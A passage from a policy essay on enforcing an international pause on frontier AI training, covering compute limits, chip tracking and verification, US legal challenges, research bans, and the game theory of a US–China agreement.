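| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 81 days | 7 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 9 days | 1.8 hours |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 3 days | 11 minutes |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run at the legal limit would, after five years, match a run with about half of Grok 4's compute today. If it falls tenfold a year, a legal run would pass Grok 4 before the end of the third year. To keep capability constant over five years, the authority would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the threefold rate and 10¹⁹ FLOP at the tenfold rate. The last rows of the tenfold columns are hard to believe because few trends that steep continue for five years, and a treaty meant to stop the trend would make that even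 less likely.

### Whether the regulated field must keep growing

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that a regulator would face this problem every year and could solve it only by regulating more. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so more and more countries and companies can afford a given capability. A regime that began with a few frontier companies and their specialised chips would have to extend to other firms and then to ordinary computers. He also sees no clear line between AI and other software and expects the agency to expand anyway, as agencies often do, so it might eventually cover most software and hardware.

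Hanson's figure measures the price of answers, which also falls when chips get cheaper and sellers compete. The price study that found a threefold fall tried to remove both effects. Tenfold is therefore at the high end of what his evidence supports for training compute, though it matches Epoch AI's best guess.

He is right about the direction. Scher and colleagues also say that if the compute needed falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The limit would fall from sixteen H100s to one after two and a half years, and to a fifteenth of one after five, which is within reach of a gaming computer. Their draft also supports his point that no line separates AI from other computing. It defines a cluster by speed, whatever the chips are for, so it already includes every supercomputer.

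How soon this happens depends on the margin of safety at the start. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, but suppose it is 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times the limit in the draft. The compute and cluster limits could then stay the same for about four years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or two years if it falls tenfold. The regulator would have to monitor single H100s after nearly seven years in the first case and just over three in the second. Higher limits would shorten these periods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁷ would leave no margin in this example.

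One reply to Hanson is that regulators can plan for better methods. Carlsmith suggests rules that become stricter over time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the change would remain only if the United States and China both agreed. This makes a pause more durable, but it also supports Hanson's point, because each time a limit is lowered, the rule covers more people.

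A better reply is that his trend comes from years of unrestricted development. Carlsmith expects progress in methods to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on it, with less compute for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives this reply some experimental support. It compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be a few inventions that save more compute as training runs grow. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

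If a pause reduced the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the regulator in the example above would have about 18 years, instead of seven, before it had to monitor single chips.

But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain more of the progress than better algorithms do, and a compute limit would not stop people from improving data. They could also distil stronger models that already exist. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. A pause would therefore slow progress beyond the present frontier more than it would slow others in reaching it. An engineer who replied to Hanson added that researchers have more ideas than they have had the compute to test, so they could test them during a pause. AI systems that do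 research could speed this up further.

Scher and colleagues would close these gaps by restricting the research itself. That might delay the need to regulate home computers, but it would mean regulating scientists. Carlsmith thinks that monitoring strict enough to rule out secret research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. He expects compute limits to work for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about pauses that last decades.

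Hanson's argument is strong against a pause lasting decades but weak against one that lasts two or three years and starts with a low limit. A treaty could also guard against the growth he fears by setting the smallest cluster that any authority may ever monitor, say one H100-equivalent. If safety later required monitoring smaller clusters, the parties would have to negotiate a new treaty or let the old one lapse, so no agency could start monitoring home computers on its own.

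## Detecting and stopping a forbidden training run

A limit on training compute works only if an authority can detect a run that exceeds it and stop it before it finishes. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, and a company secretly plans one of 10²⁶. With 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take 116 days. The chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. A company that only wanted to cross the limit could do so in about the same time with 100 chips, for about $3 million. The authority has a good chance of catching the larger run but a poor chance of catching the smaller one.

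*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls its design for such an authority a "Compute Pause Button". It has three parts. Technical containment builds limits into the chips, traceability records who makes, owns and uses them, and regulatory authority is the legal power to refuse a sale, stop a run and punish a violation. Each part depends on the others. Regulators would struggle to enforce a law against secret clusters without knowing where the chips are, and a chip registry would be of little use to them without the legal power to act on it.

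Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used. They add that access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed into a data centre can count its chips today. The table covers a forbidden run from the chip factory to the shutdown.

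| Stage | What the authority can do | Is it ready? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and sale | Register each AI chip and record every transfer | Needs an agreement more than new technology | Chipmakers and owners |
| Cloud rental | Make providers check who their customers are | Banks already make similar checks | Cloud providers |
| Location | Count chips on site and install cameras | Yes | The data centre's owner |
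| Location | Have chips report where they are | Needs more secure chips | Chipmakers, but no access to the site |
| Construction and power | Use satellites, power data and suppliers' records | Satellites work above about 10 megawatts | Nobody for satellites, suppliers for records |
| Training | Limit the data links between groups of chips | Nearly, with small changes to existing equipment | The owner |
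| Training | Repeat part of the declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | The owner, who must share code and data |
| Training | Give chips a licence that runs out | Within a year in weak form, several years in strong form | Chipmakers and owners |
| Any stage | Reward insiders who report violations | Yes | An insider |
| Any stage | Use spies, intercepted messages and payment records | Yes | Nobody |
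| Shutdown | Cut the power | Yes, at a monitored site | Nobody, once inspectors control the site |

### Buying the chips

Few companies can supply 10,000 AI chips. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an authority could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They assess only whether this is technically possible. Halting production would also hurt many industries unrelated to frontier AI.

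In the Pause Button design, each chip gets a cryptographic identifier when it is made. A registry lists its owner, location and declared use, and auditors compare the entries with factory output and shipping papers. Customs officers seize chips that aren't registered. A company planning a secret training run would have to divert chips during shipping, find an owner willing to lie, or use chips made before the registry began.

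These older chips are the largest gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The 10,000-chip run needs only 0.05% of the world's stock. However, if the authority tracks all new chips, it has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

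The company could also rent its chips. Cloud providers would have to confirm its identity, ask what it plans to train and report suspicious use, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to carry out its anti-money-laundering checks properly.

Registered chips can still be moved. A chip could show roughly where it is by signing a message with a secret key and sending it to servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it can be. The method fails if the owner extracts the key, since another device could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect it to require better protection against tampering. Inspectors with cameras could start checking chips' locations immediately, but only where governments let them in.

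### Finding the building

The 10,000-chip run is a borderline case, because 10,000 H100s need roughly 10 megawatts and satellites reliably detect data centres only above about that size. Cooling equipment distinguishes these buildings from others. The 100-chip run would need about a hundredth of the power and could fit in an ordinary building. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large sites.

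*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts. It also suggests adapting the checks made by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who compare nuclear sites with their declared designs. Similar checks could show that a declared data centre has no hidden room full of chips. All these methods would be hard to apply to well-guarded sites and to training spread over many small clusters.

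Spreading a training run across several sites is getting easier. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in January 2025 that they could train over links with about a hundredth of the capacity previously needed and get comparable results. An authority therefore does better to track chips than to search for buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, but the eight proposals they reviewed focus on declared chips. If methods keep improving at recent rates, in roughly two to four years 100 chips could do work that now takes 10,000.

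### Checking what declared chips are doing

A company might instead hide its run in a data centre that inspectors know about. Suppose it declares 100,000 chips and says they all answer customers' questions with existing models. Over 116 days, these chips provide 278 million chip-hours, and the 10,000-chip run needs 28 million. If the company can account for more than 90% of the chip-hours, too few are left for the run. To rule out a 100-chip run at the same site, it would have to account for more than 99.9%.

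Inspectors could check the company's account by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing results. They would need the company's code and data, so they would have to work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. A less intrusive check is to infer from power use and other outside measurements whether chips are training a model or running one. A government trying to disguise its training could probably defeat this check, though brief access to the code would make the check more reliable.

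The two main studies of these methods disagree about how useful it would be to limit the links between chips. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. The slow link could carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips share during training. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising in November 2024. DeepMind's results appeared two months later, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects only modest benefits in the near term, which is the safer assumption for planning.

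Another approach is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would count operations and attach a receipt to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would show how much compute went into the finished weights. The total matters because a company could get around a simple cap on each chip by splitting one large run into many small ones. The Pause Button report expects these devices to need several years of research. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

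Offline licensing, which needs no internet connection, could come sooner. Each chip would have a budget of operations, and when this ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the authority issued a new licence. Intel already sells processors with features it can activate later. Chipmakers could add the licences to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a well-funded owner might tamper with the software or forge a licence.

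### Insiders and intelligence

A secret training run also depends on the people involved keeping quiet. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI authority could offer similar rewards, along with protection from retaliation and asylum for the whistleblower's family.

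Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments, and can intercept messages. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other by its own technical means and forbid interference with that monitoring. These methods don't require a suspected government's consent, so they are especially important if that government is running the project itself.

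A tip or an intercepted message rarely proves a violation, so someone has to visit the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so an AI treaty that relied on it would have a strong legal precedent but no practical record to draw on. It would be wiser to make short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one isn't an accusation.

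Insiders may also become less useful over time. If AI systems take over most of the work of training new models, fewer people will know about a secret run, and perhaps none of them will be willing to report it.

### Stopping the run and punishing those responsible

At a monitored site, inspectors can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Licences that expire would stop the chips even without a visit. They also shift the burden of delay to the developer, who, once its licence has run out, has to wait while the authority investigates.

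Police can seize the chips at a hidden site if the national government cooperates. If it doesn't, other countries can refuse to sell it chips, chipmaking machines and software updates. These measures take time to have an effect, and a 116-day run could finish first.

An order to stop should also cover the weights, because an interrupted run leaves a partly trained model that the company could finish elsewhere. Model locking would help prevent this. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, so nobody could use them on other hardware without a key from the authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that model locking needs one to five years of development. Locking would not prevent the developer from misusing the model on the original chips.

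Nuclear inspections show that detecting a violation does not guarantee stopping it. The IAEA uncovered undeclared enrichment sites in Iran and found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

Companies are easier to punish than states, but a company might accept a fine the size of TD Bank's to have the most capable model in the world. Penalties for individuals would be harder to treat as a business cost. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts and makes false certification a crime. A pause law could require chief executives to certify training runs in the same way.

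### Surviving a challenge in American courts

An American developer ordered to stop would probably sue. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat a law that makes developers get approval before they train or release a model. They believe such a law can survive in court if Congress drafts it carefully.

Administrative law is the largest obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle major economic or political questions. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. No existing agency has clear authority to restrict frontier AI in general. President Biden's order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act. That act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so it would be a weak basis for a pause.

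Even an agency with the authority may act too slowly. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, public comment usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. In eight months, better methods could cut the compute needed for a given capability by half or more.

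Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. This would save time, but it would make regulatory capture harder to notice, because public comments let outsiders see which companies asked for which changes. Congress could avoid part of the problem by writing a schedule of falling limits into the law. The agency would then need a new rule only to depart from the schedule.

The First Amendment protects speech, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided how far that protection extends to AI models. In a 1990s case about encryption software, lower courts treated code that people read and discuss as speech, but not code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected and that weights probably aren't. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help.

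If training or releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence for it is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts accept such licences if the law sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, allows appeals to a judge and makes the government justify each refusal. That last requirement conflicts with a rule that developers must prove their models safe, so adopting such a rule is legally risky.

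A plain compute limit would be easier to defend in court because it counts operations, regardless of what a model might output. A court could treat it as content-neutral. The government would then have to show only that the limit is substantially related to an important interest, and developers could still train smaller models. Tests for particular answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, depend on content and face a stricter standard. However, Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, an outright ban would come close to the kind of prior restraint that courts almost never allow. A pause law would be legally safer with a fixed end date, detailed findings about the danger and a process for granting exceptions.

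The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to treat people equally and follow fair procedures, and the Fifth places similar duties on the federal government. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. An AI developer could demand a hearing before it lost a licence. Courts make exceptions for urgent dangers, such as diseased food, so the law should define the emergencies in which officials may stop a training run first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Licences that expire unless renewed would keep developers from claiming a permanent right to train.

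Equal treatment is a smaller worry unless officials single out one company without a rational reason. A universal restriction is easier to defend on this point than a selective one because it applies the same limit to everyone. Companies with half-finished runs might still demand compensation for the money they had already spent. Mark and Scher leave that question open.

### Restricting research

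The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be harder to enforce than its compute limits, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips. According to a 2025 study cited by Scher, around half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s. That is below the 16 H100s the draft leaves unmonitored, so much of this research could continue on legal hardware.

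Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including some that prevent violations instead of detecting them. Known AI companies could let software scan their code and report only suspected violations. Full-time inspectors could work inside the companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. These statements would cost little, but a determined company could find people willing to lie.

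His most useful proposal is to check new methods when someone tries to use them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on a big cluster, which inspectors would monitor. Reviewing the code of every training run there would show whether it used methods that nobody knew when the ban began. A secret project could still develop new methods, but it could not easily apply them at scale.

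Scher also expects a criminal ban to reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. It may be too optimistic if AI systems do the research, since they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Inspectors could scan what models are asked to do, but this would give high confidence only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

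He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. Secret data centres worry him most, because a project could use them both to test ideas and to run AI researchers. A ban could therefore slow progress at known companies, but no treaty should depend on it to stop a well-funded government.

American courts would be another obstacle. Mark and Scher expect them to treat a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A blanket ban on AI research would probably fail this test. A ban on certain experiments might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the results, because it restricts conduct more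 than speech.

### What certainty costs in secrets and privacy

Counting a company's chips reveals little sensitive information. Inspectors learn how much computing power the company owns and where it is, which competitors can often estimate anyway, and chips that report their own location might give only the general area. Military sites are the exception, because governments may want to hide the sites' existence. This level of inspection is enough to make a forbidden training run on 10,000 newly made chips difficult.

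Checking that declared chips aren't training a forbidden model can expose a company's secrets. Measurements of power and network use can reveal how busy the company is, and rerunning its work to check it exposes code, data and possibly model weights. A data centre that held such material from several developers would attract thieves. Processors that monitor the chips could confirm how much compute was used without showing anyone the code, so governments should fund their development before they are needed. Companies would then have less reason to refuse access by citing trade secrets, as some already do with outside evaluators.

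Enforcing a research ban affects individual researchers as well as companies. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, undercover operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established their reliability. These measures would still miss some small experiments.

Enforcing a limit that covers only very large runs therefore requires chip records, site visits and some checks on workloads, while enforcing a limit near 10²⁴ FLOP also requires searching for clusters of about a hundred chips. Negotiators who choose the lower limit should agree in advance which buildings and records inspectors may search and who must approve each search.

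## Getting rival states to accept the same limit

Inspectors need a government's consent to enter its data centres, so a pause covering the United States and China will work only if both governments want it and keep wanting it when they have a chance to cheat.

### When restraint pays

Carlsmith thinks that describing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, may make the problem look harder than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back faces a 50% risk of human extinction. If the rival builds it alone, the country puts the risk at 60%, because it trusts the rival's safety work less than its own. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%.

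The best choice also depends on how much the country values a world led by its rival. In the table, a world led by the country itself is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If neither country rushes, the outcome is worth the average of a world it leads and a world its rival leads. If both race, each wins half the time. Only the first three risks come from Carlsmith. The values and the 55% are invented.

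| What the two countries do | Extinction risk | Value if a rival-led world is worth 40 | Value if it is worth 0 | Value if it is worth 40 and the country sees no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10% | 63 | 45 | 70 |
| The country races alone | 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The rival races alone | 60% | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| Both race | 55% | 33 | 25 | 70 |

If a rival-led world is worth 40 to the country, it should do whatever its rival does. Holding back is worth 63 and racing 50 if the rival holds back, but holding back is worth only 16 and racing 33 if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. If a rival-led world is worth nothing, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the country is in a prisoner's dilemma.

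A stag hunt still requires trust. With the values above, a country does better by holding back only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too. Verification therefore helps even when neither side wants to cheat, because it reassures each side about the other. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will betray it can cause that betrayal.

The example also assumes that governments are very afraid of AI. Suppose a government scales all three of Carlsmith's risks down by the same factor. If it values a rival-led world at 40, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once it puts the risk of racing alone below about 35%. If it values that world at 80, the threshold is about 12%. A government that thinks extinction is possible but unlikely will therefore probably want both to make an agreement and to break it.

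A government that sees no risk has no reason to sign, as the last column shows. It gets 70 whether both countries race or both hold back, and a pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Its rival, expecting it to race, will race too. China may be fairly close to this position. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes a Chinese view of AI as a means to other ends, in which human-level general AI is less central to leading developers' thinking. A government in this position would need evidence of the danger, or some other benefit, before agreeing to a pause.

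Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which two racing countries add to each other's risk. If a joint race carried a 70% risk and a rival-led world were worth 80, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced (32 against 27). He claims only that nobody should assume the worst case, not that this one is real.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, starts from the harder case, in which a leader and a follower are in a prisoner's dilemma and each will cheat unless monitoring deters it. The key factor is the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive.

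The follower in his main example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, and research speed stays constant, then

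catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With u = 4, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress and the catch-up time is twice the lead, so a six-month lead gives 12 months. With no diffusion, the catch-up time would equal the lead. In the dispute over distillation, this means that if Chinese developers depend less on American models than US agencies claim, the United States has less time to react than its lead and the claimed level of copying would suggest.

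During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up sooner. In the example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and to 5.7 after two.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries need and whether they would pay for it. He values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If monitoring exposes a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches

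(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

As the window shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster to keep that chance at 32%. For a window of w months, they need a monthly detection rate of m = 0.383/w. This monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and no country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.056, which means the window must be at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that length after 18.9 months, and from then on monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

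| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of half | 10.8 |
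| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

The 31.8 months in the third row is the point where the game stops applying, not a breaking point. Gan's hypothetical pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up.

None of these dates is a forecast, because almost every input is assumed:

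- The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios. Gan worked backwards from them to the strength of diffusion, which nobody has measured.
- Computing power doubles every six months.
- The leader's own window is fixed at 12 months. If it shrinks too, cooperation can end after 12.4 months.
- The values of survival and control, the cost of monitoring and the risks in the game are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the first two.
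- Inspectors never raise a false alarm.

The conclusions also depend on how dangerous AI is. Gan assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race for his main example. When he uses the 80% risk from the scenario behind his model, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough for the leader to restart it, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

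Even where deterrence works, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A government afraid of extinction would hardly accept that. Reducing the chance to 10% would require an initial rate of 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country in the example would pay for.

Overtaking the leader may not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the level at which the leader paused, but the leader still reaches AI better than the top human experts first. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

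His most useful result for a treaty designer is that an agreement can be unstable even when the gap in capability is stable. In his equations, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep it from shrinking. Outside the model, better methods would still shorten the window.

### Slowing down at home while the rival races

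Gan also tests what happens if the leader restrains its own companies and the follower signs nothing. He begins with a 75% chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe. A ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development whenever the danger gets too high, lowers that to 65%. A rule that makes researchers work with a months-old model lowers it to 68%. The second rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants in American law.

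If the follower keeps racing, both rules increase the total risk to the world, from 80% when both countries race at full speed to 97% with the ceiling and 87% with the older models. Both rules slow the leader when its AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up and the world spends longer with two dangerous programmes instead of one.

In the same model, some kinds of restraint by one country still lower the total risk. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort to safety, the risk falls from 80% to 29%. If it instead spends 25% of its computing power on safety throughout, taking that power from customers, the risk falls to 57% and the leader doesn't slow down.

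The finding also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other one. If the loser's programme can still cause a catastrophe, the risk is 99% with no rules, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older models, so the rules barely change it. The solo pause then leaves a risk of 94%. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption, so what happens after the pause matters more than its length.

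### Plan A and its five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly. In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

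That announcement calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries follow their own incentives and sometimes try to thwart it. The plan is therefore better evidence of what an agreement could contain than of whether Washington would sign it.

A 60-month pause is much longer than Gan finds cooperation can last. Even when he doubles the speed-up period before superhuman AI to 36 months and the pause to 72 months, cooperation ends after 19.1 months, or 27.8 with matched safety research. The comparison is rough because his pause starts at a lower level of AI than Plan A's.

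Plan A would also make the rivals more alike. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes "Total Research Transparency", under which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models. This makes secret research less valuable but also removes the lead that gives America time to respond. Between equally matched rivals, Gan's agreement lasts only if a cheater needs a long lead to win. Cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is enough, and it ends after 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is needed.

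The plan does have a threat that Gan's model lacks. Under "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", each country could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own. Destroying chips could be a faster response than restarting research, and in Gan's example each month saved is worth about four months of agreement. But such a drastic threat is hard to believe when the violation is small, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that, beyond this threat, the plan barely explains how the governments would decide what each may do with its chips.

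One reader of the announcement wanted to ban the publication of new methods and station Chinese and American experts in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then know the most efficient methods and could use them in secret. The deal would survive only if each government feared AI enough to comply even when it could cheat undetected, as in the stag hunt. A third preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would stop the part of Gan's clock that comes from computing power.

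Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the bargaining problem is more serious than the technical one. Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. But if the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

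China would gain from a ceiling at America's present level and lose from a freeze. Gan's results suggest that a ceiling, though easier for Beijing to sign, might be harder to keep once China had caught up. They also suggest a compromise using concessions, such as lower tariffs, that don't speed up AI development in the country that is behind. The country with less to gain from cooperating decides how long the agreement lasts, so these concessions could extend it without shortening anyone's response window.

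### Koonin's case against a treaty

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doesn't think better terms would help. In his paper for the Hoover Institution, *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts rules on how people use AI within a country but makes three objections to limiting its development worldwide.

He first objects that inspectors would have nothing to find. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, and even biological weapons leave some traces, such as vaccination campaigns or orders for dangerous DNA sequences. A training run looks like any other heavy computing, he argues, and a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

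That is true of small models but badly overstated for frontier models, which now take thousands of chips to train. Koonin's example of an undetectable model has 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the largest training runs could be hidden. His objection will get stronger as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

The second objection is that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Koonin points to the climate agreements of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, whose results fell far short of their goals, and to repeated violations of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Restraint in AI would require countries to give up military power as well as money. He expects that democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could in effect choose whether to comply, so a treaty would restrain the wrong side.

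The climate comparison is only partly fair. A country that emits carbon keeps the profit and shares the damage with everyone, whereas a country that loses control of its own AI could be destroyed by it. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to hold back even without monitoring. Koonin's argument is stronger for governments that don't believe it. Gan also cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can keep costly promises when they can check each other's compliance. Nearly every country joined that treaty, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

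Koonin's third objection is political. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI helps with diagnosis, drug discovery, farming and teaching, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all press for an end to the restraint. He doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. A pause that left existing models in use would provoke less opposition at first, but the opposition would grow as people saw what they were missing. The objection is stronger against a pause of decades than against one of a year or two.

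Koonin wants America to stay at the frontier and governments to agree on a few narrow prohibitions rather than a general treaty. He suggests prohibiting lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants public money for research into how models work internally, which could make later agreements easier to verify. In another Hoover paper, the historian Niall Ferguson calls instead for a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

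AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* rejects Koonin's view of verification. It argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown possible and only political will is missing. It predicts that China would have a strong incentive to agree if the dangers became obvious and America slowed its own companies and offered mutual audits. That prediction is reasonable if both governments are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, America's slowdown would give China a chance to catch up until the audits began.

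### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted any limit on training. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that when Amodei asked for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Trump called the idea a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy.

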